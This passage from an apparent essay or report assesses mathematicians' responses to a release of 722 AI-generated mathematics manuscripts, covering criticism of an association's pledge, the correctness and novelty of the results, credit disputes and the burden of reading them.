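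Jérôme Buzzi objected that OpenAI could simply have hired academics to teach it the field's standards. His objection is strong in one respect. OpenAI already employed mathematicians and mentioned internal discussions in September about how to prepare the field. Those mathematicians presumably knew how to cite a paper, so a lack of advice was probably not the main reason for the poor scholarship.

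But employees would find it hard to publish a list of demands to their own employer that begins with a request to stop. The Advisory Group could publish one, and anyone can now check OpenAI's actions against it, as the AHM began to do the day after the release. The group's public criticism is therefore probably more useful than its technical advice, and it also makes it harder for OpenAI to present the group as a supporter.

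Buzzi would have preferred mathematicians to spend their energy on organising themselves and understanding the new tools. Thousands of others can still do that while nine serve on an advisory panel. The greater risk is that universities and journalists treat the panel as speaking for the whole profession and pay less attention to everyone else. Hairer said that the members were not a representative sample, but OpenAI has little reason to emphasise this.

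Because the members are unpaid and free to criticise OpenAI in public, they could also resign together if the company keeps citing their advice while rejecting their main request. Resigning would probably embarrass OpenAI more than any further recommendation, but the members would lose whatever influence they have over the next release.

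## Criticism of the statement and the pledge

Much of the most developed criticism that applies to the AHM was written in response to something else. Readers, some of them anonymous, commented under Tao's repost of the AHM statement, but most of the longer signed essays responded to the Fields medallists' declaration or to a general mood among mathematicians. Many of these essays appeared on Proofs and Prompts, which also published the AHM's founding notice. Four mathematicians started the site as a public forum, according to a note by Chu.

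Some of these arguments count against what the AHM wrote, but others are objections to a ban on AI in mathematics, which the AHM has not proposed. In its statement, the AHM asks mathematicians to stop working with one company, and about a third of its members remain free to use AI in their research.

### Answers the public could use

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, made the fullest case against keeping AI away from open problems. In *AI and Mathematics* (Juhász, 2026), published on 24 October, he asks what could justify deliberately closing off a route to discoveries that would benefit the public. Without naming the people he disagrees with, he says that some want to reserve certain problems for humans and others want a blanket ban.

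Juhász presents these opponents with a dilemma. If the problems have no value outside mathematics, the public may wonder why it pays people to study them. If they do have value, keeping AI away from them holds back science. Juhász believes they have value, and points out that researchers on cancer detection and treatment have applied dynamics, partial differential equations and topological data analysis, and that more abstract branches may prove useful later.

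He then imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but prefer to run the experiments themselves because they would understand more at the end. Hardly anyone would accept that. He calls a prohibition that protects a familiar kind of work "a form of Luddism" and compares its supporters to a coachman who sees the first cars and says the real purpose of travel was the scenery.

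The comparison with a cure is less convincing for pure mathematics. A patient can take a drug without understanding it, but a theorem usually helps an engineer or a doctor only after someone notices where it applies. Cohn's point about people who ask the wrong question is relevant here.

The dilemma also leaves out problems that are valuable partly because people work on them. Publishing the answers to a textbook's exercises does little for the public and makes the book worse for teaching. A research problem can be valuable both for its answer and for the work people do on it, so Juhász's argument is strongest when somebody is waiting for the answer.

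Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist at Geneva and the IHES near Paris, had made a similar distinction in August. In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) says it would be "absurd" to deny that AI will help with problems that have direct and urgent applications. But he thinks that what helps some areas of mathematics may suit others badly. Although he wrote before the AHM existed and does not speak for it, his distinction is a better reply to Juhász than anything in the AHM's statement, which does not discuss applications.

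Juhász also considers the view that mathematics is closer to art than to science. Even then, he says, it should enrich society as a whole, and he doubts that the general public would see a purely human solution as superior to one found with AI. He accepts that people may value a human proof as they value a handmade object, and expects human proofs and those found with AI to coexist. This is fairly close to the position of the AI-free caucus, whose members "affirm the inherent value of human mathematics", in the words of the Association for Human Mathematics. His argument gives him reason to object to mathematicians who want to stop other people from using AI, but not to those who only abstain from it themselves.

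His main argument therefore doesn't apply to most of what the AHM has asked for. It applies better to Weinreich, who, according to Silicon Reckoner, argues for "total opposition", and to Chu's proposed moratorium. But the AHM also has working groups on journals and hiring. If one of them proposed that journals reject theorems proved with AI, the rule would affect authors who had never joined the AHM, and the AHM would have to explain how the public benefited.

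If, as Juhász argues, an answer can benefit people outside mathematics, the AHM's October statement was wrong to reject so flatly the idea that the release advances the subject. But Juhász has in mind a proof that people can read and check, and OpenAI's papers varied in how well they met that description.

### Whether OpenAI needed permission

An obvious objection to the AHM's sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" is that people can do mathematics without being asked. Nobody owns a conjecture. An amateur does not need a professor's consent to prove one, and it is hard to see why a company would. Unlike the objection to a ban, this one concerns something the AHM wrote.

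In the Navier–Stokes dispute, some people were upset that OpenAI had started work after hearing a rumour that others were close to a solution. Juhász separates competition from the questions of who deserves credit and how people treat ideas they hear in confidence, and he does not excuse OpenAI's alleged failures on the last two. But the AHM doesn't mention credit or confidences in its sentence. It objects to OpenAI doing the work at all, which is a complaint about competition, and mathematicians compete all the time.

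The AHM did not explain the sentence. Duminil-Copin had put the complaint more carefully, asking whether mathematicians "truly need and should really welcome" a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs. People are entitled to do many things that others don't welcome, so on this reading OpenAI needed no permission, and to make its case the AHM must show that the work did harm.

Chu's first essay suggests another reply, that mathematicians should decide together whether to use AI on a famous conjecture. That would be a good reason to consult them, but it would not give them a veto unless open problems belonged to the profession, which people outside it have little reason to accept.

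The Advisory Group's request that companies stop testing hard problems on internal models does not depend on ownership either. AGMAI objects to models that other scientists cannot use, so a company could meet that objection by sharing its model, without asking anyone's permission to try a problem.

### Jobs and status

Critics also accuse mathematicians of protecting themselves. The Association for Human Mathematics made this charge easier to bring by saying at its founding that it wanted to protect "mathematics and its practitioners". Juhász admits that he too fears for his job and finds the fear understandable, but he complains that many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research.

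In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), colleagues at MIT, distinguish AI's effect on mathematical knowledge from its effect on the profession. They call the rapid advances "thrilling" for the growth of mathematical knowledge, then ask whether human mathematicians will still have a role and whether there will be enough jobs. The advances could be good for knowledge even if they are bad for the profession.

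The AHM's argument could be right even if its motive were selfish, and OpenAI has a much larger financial interest in the dispute. AHM members also give up any chance of paid work for an AI company, which is a sacrifice for some, though probably not for the many whom no company would have hired. Self-interest also does not determine what people believe, since Juhász worries about his own job and still opposes excluding AI.

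The AHM has to show that protecting mathematicians also protects everyone else. It makes that connection on its home page by saying that mathematical progress requires human expertise. If that is true, a society that lets the profession shrink will eventually get worse mathematics. But if AI systems can supply the expertise, the AHM is only defending a group of workers, which is respectable but gives the public less reason to support it.

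The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument in his blog post *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen 2026), published on 12 September in response to the Fields medallists' declaration. He rejected the most cynical readings of the declaration. He said that economists face the same future, in which fewer people carry the subject's basic ideas in their heads because they can get the right answer from a machine. He found this disturbing, partly because so much of his own status depends on thinking like an economist.

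But Cowen also expects enormous benefits that nobody can yet list. He borrows the nineteenth-century French writer Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the effects of a change that people see and those they don't. It is much easier for a mathematician to see a thesis topic disappear than to see the work that somebody will do in ten years because the theorem was available.

The medallists wrote that the effect on mathematics would depend largely on the people in charge of the technology. Cowen finds no argument for this in their text and thinks more depends on how well mathematicians adapt. He suggests that universities could give pay, promotion and status to people who explain theorems that an AI system has already proved. He expects companies only to "act like companies". He also says mathematicians will have to get used to being the AIs' subordinates.

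This is good advice, and it is compatible with some of the AHM's work. The association's hiring group could recommend the rewards that Cowen describes. But Cowen gives the companies too little responsibility. Someone who wants to explain how a model found a proof needs the prompts, a readable paper and preferably the model, and in October OpenAI decided how much of each to provide.

Cowen also predicted that funding for mathematics would rise considerably, at least for some years. The Simons Foundation's programme a month later is a small sign that he may be right, though part of it is computing power rather than cash.

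### Who gets to take part

The charge of gatekeeping concerns people whom mathematics was already treating badly. On 4 December Alice Barbora Tumpach, a researcher affiliated with the University of Lille who works in Vienna, welcomed AI for causing a change she had hoped to see for decades. In *What AI can do for math*, Tumpach (2026) introduces herself as a female mathematician from a family of immigrants. She adds that readers who stop reading at that sentence will have proved her point about the field's culture.

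Tumpach wants every mathematical paper to state what resources its author had, and she begins with her own. Her permanent post is in a different country from her family, so she holds a temporary one and lives on a competitive scholarship. The AHM defends the profession's independence and speaks for "mathematicians" and the vision of progress they share. Someone in Tumpach's position has good reason to be wary of that, because the profession has not treated all its members equally well.

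The pledge does not make clear whether members may use AI to improve their language. AHM members promise to publish only their own writing "as opposed to outputs of AI tools". This could allow grammar correction, on the view that it resembles a spell-checker, or forbid it, on the view that the corrected sentence is an output. Tumpach, who is not a native English speaker, used a basic language model to correct her grammar, and Etingof and Gerovitch say they used ChatGPT to improve the exposition of their ideas. The stricter the reading, the more the rule burdens people who have to publish in a foreign language, since native speakers give up much less by signing the pledge.

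The AHM says it made the rule because people should write mathematics. That does not settle whether Tumpach's sentences are still hers after a model corrects them, and most people would probably say they are. A member could ask a colleague to read the draft instead, although a researcher on a temporary contract may have fewer colleagues to ask.

Even so, the gatekeeping charge does not help OpenAI much. Tumpach also discloses that she has no access to a professional AI account. If the best tools are expensive or a company keeps them to itself, AI can give a further advantage to people who already have several. The AHM has not proposed a way to give poorer mathematicians the tools that richer ones can buy. The Advisory Group's call for equitable access addresses this problem more directly.

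### The culture that the AHM wants to return to

The AHM closes its statement by urging mathematicians "to return to a vision of science that centers human understanding". Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, doubts that they ever had one. In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) argues that the profession has always cared most about being first. It valued the first proof of a theorem above a nicer proof of a known one, and certainly above a beautiful explanation, which might earn applause or a compliment. He calls the memory of a community built on shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". In his view, AI companies took the culture of mathematics to its extreme rather than hijacking it.

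Juhász largely agrees. He says that most mathematicians have valued solving problems more than building theories, and that a proof of a hundred-year-old conjecture almost guaranteed a place in a top journal. He says the view that problems are mere proxies for theory started to circulate only after AI began to beat people at some of these problems. He warns that AI might soon be good at theory as well.

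The timing does look convenient, but the idea is older than the technology. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding and that counting theorems doesn't measure this. Zibrowius could reply that his colleagues admired Thurston's essay but continued to reward theorems.

Juhász also questions whether the profession was as honest as some of its members now claim. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, people said that mathematicians rarely steal each other's ideas and suffer for it when they do. Juhász says that he always thinks twice before discussing unfinished work. According to him, some colleagues take an idea on purpose, while others forget the conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard, which he compares to a language model that has the conversation in its training data. He does not claim that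 this happened with Navier–Stokes.

These criticisms apply directly to the AHM's text because the AHM accused OpenAI of disregarding norms that "guarantee" ethical research. If mathematicians fairly often break those norms themselves, the norms don't guarantee much. OpenAI's conduct could still be worse, and Chu's worry about sharing ideas suggests that an old kind of misconduct does more damage once a model makes it easy.

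Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, accepts much of the criticism but draws a different lesson. In *Slow Maths* (2026), she writes that mathematicians made heroes of colleagues for technical skill and long publication lists, and gave ever larger prizes to a few people. She adds that they were amused or even flattered when a foundation put a dollar price on a short list of problems, and that they blamed international competition and a lack of money for a frantic race to publish. Her title suggests that she would prefer mathematicians to work more slowly.

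Zibrowius's history suggests that "return" is the wrong word, but it does not show that the AHM's goal is a bad one, since a profession can be right to hold an ideal it fails to live up to. Someone who read only the October statement could easily think that the system had been fine until OpenAI arrived. The AHM's founding notice was better on this point, since it invited people who had thought about how "to improve the current system".

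### A verdict after one day

Cowen had called the medallists' complaints "oddly early" and suggested that they really meant they had not enjoyed the first week or two of an intellectual revolution. He recommended patience and a little celebration. His criticism of the timing fits the AHM's statement better than the medallists' complaints, because the statement came only a day after the release.

AHM members could reply that they were judging a way of publishing, and that nobody needs to read 722 papers to object to their being released together without human authors. This is a fair defence of the passage about a "publication model". But the AHM also rejects the claim that the release advances mathematics, and whether it does depends on what the papers contain.

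Timothy Nguyen argues on Proofs and Prompts that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before. This is also a reason to wait, since a proof that seems opaque today may look ordinary to people who have grown up with better ways of reading it. But people had time to adjust to the earlier changes, and those changes cannot show how people will cope with several hundred results in one evening.

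Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto shares some of Nguyen's optimism but does not recommend patience. Litt (2026) assumes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, and argues that human understanding can deepen even as the production of interesting mathematics depends less on it. This contradicts the AHM's general claim that automated production undermines the foundations of the field, though he published the essay three weeks before the October release.

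In an August talk called *The End of Mathematics*, Litt also described a future in which badly designed institutions cause human understanding to stall, and perhaps mathematical progress too, even though AI can do the work superbly. He considers this a plausible default if universities don't adapt, and says he shares this view with many opponents of AI. If he is right, waiting is risky, and although the AHM judged the papers too quickly, it may have been right to start work on hiring and teaching when it did.

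### What abstaining costs students

The last objection is that a professor who refuses to use AI leaves students unprepared. Najib Idrissi's *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) gives some idea of what those students might miss. Idrissi, of Université Paris Cité, describes using language models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake, then reads the argument critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, partly because different models' errors are not independent, but their objections often save him time.

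Students are more likely to learn this skill from a supervisor who practises it. Those who never learn it may have to compete for jobs against people who can test ten ideas in a week. Abstaining on principle is a much bigger risk for a doctoral student with two years of funding left than for a tenured professor.

The objection applies to the AI-free caucus but hardly to the promises that all AHM members must make. A member outside the caucus could teach students everything Idrissi describes, as long as they wrote the teaching materials themselves.

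The AHM replies to the general worry with the opposite one, saying on its home page that students are "losing opportunities to gain the deep understanding expected of mathematicians". Both claims can be true. Idrissi can criticise a model's argument because he learned to judge proofs before such models existed, but a student who starts with the models may never learn to. A sensible course might begin without AI and introduce it later, which both the AHM's rules and Idrissi's habits would allow.

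Gallagher compares AI use to doping. She says it began with asking ChatGPT to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph. Then people asked it to do a calculation, and later to work out which calculation to do. Some institutions now supply it without limit. The comparison explains why abstaining is hard on the young. Athletes who refuse drugs lose to those who take them, so abstaining is a disadvantage unless everybody follows the same rule.

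The doping analogy does not extend to results. Other people can use a correct theorem however its author found it, but they gain nothing from a cyclist's drug-assisted victory. A ban on doping therefore deprives spectators of very little, while a similar rule for mathematics could prevent some discoveries that would be useful to the public, which is also Juhász's objection.

Idrissi also questions the view that AI should be allowed only in a supporting role. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2, a minor step, but not Theorem A, the main result. The AHM does not make this distinction. Caucus members give up using AI for both, and other members may use it for either.

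The compulsory promises would not obviously stop someone with Idrissi's research habits from joining. He shares some of the AHM's reasons, since he is "extremely concerned" about the environmental, economic and political consequences of AI. He wrote this a few days before the October release and was not responding to the AHM's statement.

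## Whether the released results are correct and new

The AHM described the October manuscripts as "purporting" to solve problems, while OpenAI announced them as "new mathematical results". OpenAI's description would be wrong for any manuscript whose proof fails or whose theorem somebody had already proved. Since 6 October, mathematicians have found a few failed proofs, but they do not seem to have found any important theorem in the release that was already known.

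### Errors and withdrawals

OpenAI made the first correction less than a day after the release, withdrawing three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. At least one of the three was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties. Weil classes are a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture.

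By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts, which brings the total with the withdrawals to 17 out of 722, or a little over 2%. If all 17 were among the manuscripts without a Lean proof, the rate for those would be about 4%. Both figures are minimums, because hardly anyone can have read most of the papers in four days, and an error in a specialised paper can go unnoticed until somebody tries to use the result.

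Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level, and there is now some evidence of how often published human papers need them. In November the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable. Nobody has checked most of OpenAI's manuscripts this way, so these errors don't show that OpenAI's papers are more reliable than human ones.

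The withdrawals also show the risk in papers that depend on one another, since one wrong sign led to three being withdrawn. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions carries the same risk because it relies on the two unconfirmed theorems. One of them concerns a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, a deep conjecture in number theory, and specialists would want to check it very carefully for its own sake. The AHM was therefore right to use the word "purporting" for the Hilbert paper.

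### How much the Lean proofs cover

OpenAI said it had Lean proofs of the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals, or about 42%. In November, Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third, possibly because it was counting result families instead of manuscripts.

Theorems with a Lean proof are correct as stated in Lean. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI, and Leech and colleagues link to an outside replication for the zeta-function theorem.

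The other 419 papers may not have to wait for a human reader. In early September Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. On 9 November the company said it could do the same job in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs at Imperial College London, predicted in September that people would start to see modern research formalised "on the fly". Trying to formalise a proof in Lean can verify it or expose a gap, so doubts about whether these papers are correct will probably shrink much faster than they would have a few years ago.

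### When a formal proof answers the wrong question

A Lean proof can be flawless and still mislead, because the computer checks only the statement that somebody typed in.

A reader has to check the Lean statements for missing conditions, as the Unique Games theorem illustrates. According to the theorem, a quick procedure can turn 3-SAT problems into Khot's colouring puzzles. If the Lean statement left out the requirement that the procedure be quick, the theorem would be trivial. A procedure with unlimited time could solve the 3-SAT problem outright, then print a puzzle whose rules can all hold together if there was a solution, or one whose rules mostly clash if there wasn't. Lean would accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on how hard the puzzles are.

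Nobody appears to have found this mistake in OpenAI's version. To rule it out, a specialist has to check how the Lean code defines running time and confirm that the number of colours stays fixed as the puzzles grow, as Khot's conjecture requires.

Such mistakes do happen. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof of number 124 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems. The Lean statement followed a version of the question from which Erdős had left out a condition. That version turned out to be much easier than the one specialists cared about, which the proof left open.

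In a larger failure, Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as "riddled with errors". Lean rejects invalid steps, so errors in a project like this usually lie in the definitions and statements, or in steps that the code assumes without proving. Independent experts were satisfied with the later work by Anthropic and Axiom, which suggests that the problem is manageable when knowledgeable people check the statements.

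By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this takes less work than reading the proofs. A number theorist could probably check the nine lines of the zeta-function statement in an afternoon.

### The Unique Games paper

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games conjecture for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions to OpenAI's paper in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said that OpenAI's paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and that it was impossible to read without AI help.

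One of her complaints was that the paper used earlier tools without discussing how they got round known results showing that certain approaches to the conjecture cannot work. When a human author leaves this out, experts usually suspect a gap in the proof. Here the Lean certificate indicates that the tools do work and that the paper fails to explain why.

Moshkovitz could still work out roughly what the proof does. Arguments in this area usually rely on a code, a redundant way of writing a message so that a few random checks will reveal whether it is written properly. The model built a new code instead of using the well-known long code or short code, and Moshkovitz called its recursive construction "alien craziness". She asked OpenAI's public model Astra what the central test guaranteed, and Astra assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

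The paper proved a conjecture that Moshkovitz had always believed and many of her colleagues doubted. She thinks there may be a more natural proof that uses a different code, and she has better reason to look for one now that she knows the theorem is true.

The best-known consequences don't depend on this argument. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the direct proofs about network splitting and similar problems start from established results, so they would still hold if the Lean code misstated Khot's conjecture.

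### The zeta function and quantum black boxes

Specialists reacted to the zeta-function paper with much less suspicion. Frank Calegari and Alex Kontorovich recognised its importance within days, and the Lean proof left little doubt. On 19 October Terence Tao's blog carried a sketch of the proof that Siegel zeros do not exist, followed a day later by a public challenge to explore arguments that rule them out. Within two weeks, people had moved from asking whether this part of the theorem was true to analysing the argument.

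The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another check on the October bound for the zeta function, because the hypothesis implies that bound. For the Dirichlet *L*-functions, the main evidence is still the October paper's own Lean proof.

Aaronson was unusually well placed to judge a third result because he had helped to pose the problem. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every operation on qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, there is some black box of ordinary yes-or-no answers that would let a quantum computer carry it out quickly. Most researchers expected that some operations would have no such black box, but OpenAI's model found that every operation has one.

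Experts have good reason to check a proof more carefully when it contradicts what most of them believe. Aaronson called the paper a "positive solution" to the problem, so he was satisfied that it addressed the question he had meant to ask. He wrote this one day after the release and did not say he had verified the argument. In the same post, he said that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet.

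He thought the theorem could matter for other questions, such as how hard it is to decode the radiation from a black hole, but only if there were an efficient way to construct the black box of answers. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results he discussed, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

Aaronson, Calegari and Moshkovitz are experts on problems that made headlines. There seems to be no public count of how many of the other manuscripts specialists have read and confirmed. AI models can help with the reading, as Astra did for Moshkovitz, but they are unreliable referees. Calegari, writing as Persiflage about a different paper, said he did not take AI reports of "serious" errors at face value, because ChatGPT often describes easily fixed mistakes that way.

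### Whether somebody had already proved them

OpenAI has overstated the novelty of its mathematical results before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. According to eWeek, the model had found solutions that already existed. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten solutions in the literature is useful, but it is different from solving open problems.

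Something similar could easily be true of a few of the October manuscripts, since a solution may already appear in an old paper under different terminology. The risk is greatest for obscure questions, and the release covers hundreds of questions in dozens of fields.

The best-known results are much less likely to have been published before, because many people had been watching those problems. Some others improve on records that specialists follow closely. One paper is about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing that combines two square tables of numbers. For tables with *n* rows, researchers had published a method by 2024 that takes roughly *n*^2.371 steps. The model's method takes at most about *n*^2.25. Another paper is about Borsuk's conjecture, that any bounded shape in *n*-dimensional space can be cut into *n* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians had known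 since 2013 that this fails in 64 dimensions, and the model found that it already fails in nine. Either result might contain errors, but it is hard to believe that somebody had already published it without specialists noticing.

A result can also be new but smaller than the headlines suggest. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems that were still open, but rightly warns that this does not mean the company had solved all three.

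### The credit dispute in August

A theorem can be new even if the main idea in its proof came from someone else. Two of OpenAI's August results caused a dispute of this kind.

One disputed result was the new limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space. The proof depended on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own, but Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that he and a collaborator had published it in 2016. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he argued that the company had effectively plagiarised his research and was deliberately "running roughshod" over earlier work.

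The other result was that a nonsofic group exists. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, was stunned at first. Then he read the paper as he would have read one by a human, and he and some colleagues traced its key step to the two earlier papers that OpenAI's announcement seemed to overlook. He accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas correctly in the paper. He objected mainly to the announcement's claim of a decade without progress, because the two papers showed that people had made progress. He blamed "the big PR machine", which he thought wanted to impress and did not care about being completely accurate.

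Fournier-Facio's complaint is well supported, since OpenAI later changed the wording of its announcement. Miller's complaint about missing credit is also supported, but his claim that the company acted deliberately is harder to establish, because a model can reproduce an argument without anyone at the company knowing where it came from. This is still a poor excuse for a company that publishes the paper. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", and those standards include checking whether an argument is already in print.

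### Whether the October manuscripts give better credit

OpenAI avoided one of the August mistakes in its October announcement. It did not say how long the problems had gone without progress, a kind of claim that had annoyed Fournier-Facio because it ignored recent work.

The papers themselves are harder to assess. They have about 23 references each, so they do not ignore the literature. But Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper "often irrelevant and confusing" and complained of "name dropping" without explanation, which is almost the opposite of Miller's complaint. A long list that mixes essential papers with incidental ones does little to help a reader find out whose idea made the proof work.

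On 24 October four mathematicians announced a public project to rewrite the papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, say that OpenAI's write-ups "can have incomplete citations" and can be difficult to understand. They invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve the write-ups, and asked for volunteers to review the changes in each field. This is probably a good way to find missing references, because the people whose work was left out are the most likely to notice. It also leaves volunteers doing work that the Advisory Group had asked the company to do.

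No accusation as specific as Miller's seems to have become widely known for the October papers. This is only weak evidence that the citations have improved. In August experts had a single document of nearly 250 pages to check. The October paper on the zeta function is almost that long, and there were 721 others. An author whose argument appears without credit in one of the less famous papers may not have read it yet.

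A missing reference matters more in these papers than in an ordinary one because no human wrote them. Calegari compared Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a book taken off the shelf of an endless library, an analogy he borrowed from Daniel Litt. He later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted that he did not know how to judge the achievement. OpenAI's October papers raise the question of human credit more directly, since almost all of them came from a single prompt. If nobody can claim the new part of a proof, the bibliography is the only place in the paper where people receive credit.

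### How well the AHM's doubts have held up

The AHM's doubts about correctness were reasonable on 7 October but are less so now. The word "purporting" no longer fits the 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs. It is still fair for many of the others, but the first readers found so few errors that "probably correct" would describe most of them better. The AHM's advice to treat the release with "due skepticism" is sound for a mathematician who wants to build on one unchecked paper, but it has little support as a judgement on the whole collection.

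Axiom's corrections are further evidence against the AHM's claim that research norms guarantee trustworthy mathematics. A Lean certificate is better evidence of a proof's validity than a referee's approval is.

The AHM had a stronger case on plagiarism, because Miller had complained in August and the October papers' citations still have gaps. But incomplete references are not the same as plagiarism, and nobody seems to have shown that an October manuscript presents a specific person's existing argument as new.

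## Whether mathematicians can absorb results at this rate

The AHM objected to OpenAI releasing "over 700 files at once", and that objection could apply even if every file were correct and new. It covers two problems: there may be too much to read, and readers may learn little from many of the proofs even after careful study. Having more readers would help only with the first problem.

### How long the reading would take

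No one appears to have timed experts reading these manuscripts, so this estimate uses an assumed 20 hours to read each one properly. One expert reading full time, at 1,800 hours a year, would need about eight years (14,440 hours) to read all 722 manuscripts, or about four years (7,440 hours) to read one from each of the 372 families.

The 20-hour figure could be too high or too low. In *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026), David Craven of the University of Birmingham guesses that he could have a commercial model write two papers a day on minor questions in his own field, and read both carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. That is about four hours per paper. But the zeta-function paper is 199 pages long, and a specialist could easily spend 100 hours on it.

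The table shows how the answer changes. In the last two columns, a group divides the manuscripts as evenly as possible, each person reads for five hours a week, and no two people read the same manuscript. With 1,000 readers, nobody has more than one manuscript, so the group takes as long as one person takes to read one manuscript.

| Hours per manuscript | One full-time reader, all 722 | One full-time reader, one per family | 100 part-time readers, all 722 | 1,000 part-time readers, all 722 |
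|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 years | 0.8 years | 6 weeks | under a week |
| 20 | 8 years | 4 years | 32 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 40 years | 21 years | 160 weeks | 20 weeks |

The AHM alone had about 1,000 members in late October, but the four-week estimate treats mathematicians as interchangeable, and an expert on percolation cannot take over a paper on elliptic curves. Extra readers also do little to speed up the reading of a single hard paper, because somebody has to follow the whole argument. At five hours a week, a 100-hour paper takes that person 20 weeks. The estimate also assumes only one reader per paper. If a field needs ten people who know each proof before others start using it, the total reading time is ten times as long.

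Still, the total is less alarming when compared with what mathematicians already produce. They posted 6,307 papers on arXiv in August, according to Craven, so 722 is about three and a half days' worth. Nobody reads all of those papers; people read the few that affect their own work, and they can treat the October release the same way. The load is heavier for anyone who wants to keep up with a whole field. A theoretical computer scientist who read one paper from each of the 40 families in that subject would need 800 hours, close to half a working year.

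### Journals and referees

The October release added to a much larger rise in the number of papers. Craven reports that monthly mathematics postings on arXiv grew from 4,040 in January to 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%. He thinks commercial models became useful for research around June, and that January 2027 could bring more than twice as many submissions as January 2026. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, since postings also vary with the academic year, but the increase is large.

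Papers usually reach journals a few weeks after they appear on arXiv. Craven doubts that journals can handle even 50% more papers. If a journal that can process 100 papers a month starts to receive 150, after a year it will have 600 papers waiting, which is six months of work, and the delay will keep growing.

The main shortage is of referees. Editors pick referees they know or who have published on the topic. Craven expects them to avoid anyone they regard as an "LLM factory", so more requests will go to a pool of experts that has not grown. Refereeing also depends on mathematicians reviewing other people's papers because they want somebody to review theirs, and a model that writes papers doesn't review any. The resulting delays are forecast rather than measured, but the forecast follows fairly directly from the arXiv numbers.

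OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub, so they did not join this queue. Craven sees little reason for AI output to go to journals. A doctoral student needs publications to get a job, while OpenAI gains more from a press release. The release will still create some work for referees, since people who simplify or extend the results will want journal credit. Referees of papers that rely on a theorem from the release will also have to decide whether to trust it.

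### Proofs that teach little

A person can check every line of a proof and still not understand it. In 1985 Lance Fortnow, then a new graduate student, spent many hours working through a handwritten manuscript by the computer scientist Johan Håstad. When he started to present it, his adviser Michael Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

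Fortnow thought OpenAI's critics were forgetting how badly people write, and two weeks after the October release he gave the original proof of the PCP theorem as an example. The theorem says that a reader can test a suitably written proof by checking a few random places in it. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof. Irit Dinur found a much clearer one more than a decade later, but other researchers were already using the theorem by then.

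Cohn accepts that human work often goes through a "slop stage", but says mathematicians try hard not to leave it there. AI solutions, he says, are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated" and full of needless calculation. He writes that reading them may be easier than solving the problem from scratch, but can be exceptionally unpleasant. By mid-October, Tao had looked at about ten of that month's papers. He found a few ideas inventive but much of the collection hard to understand, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026).

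Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are already known. She says that OpenAI did not do this and that its files "actively set back the state of the literature".

A correct but badly written proof could set mathematics back, most likely by reducing the credit someone else would get for writing a good one. Huiberts says that some ChatGPT users had already found a few of the October results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published. Her argument is convincing for those results but weaker for a theorem like Unique Games, where a badly written proof may have been the only one available for years. Huiberts believes, though, that experts would soon have found similar results anyway.

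### Tao on how companies produce results

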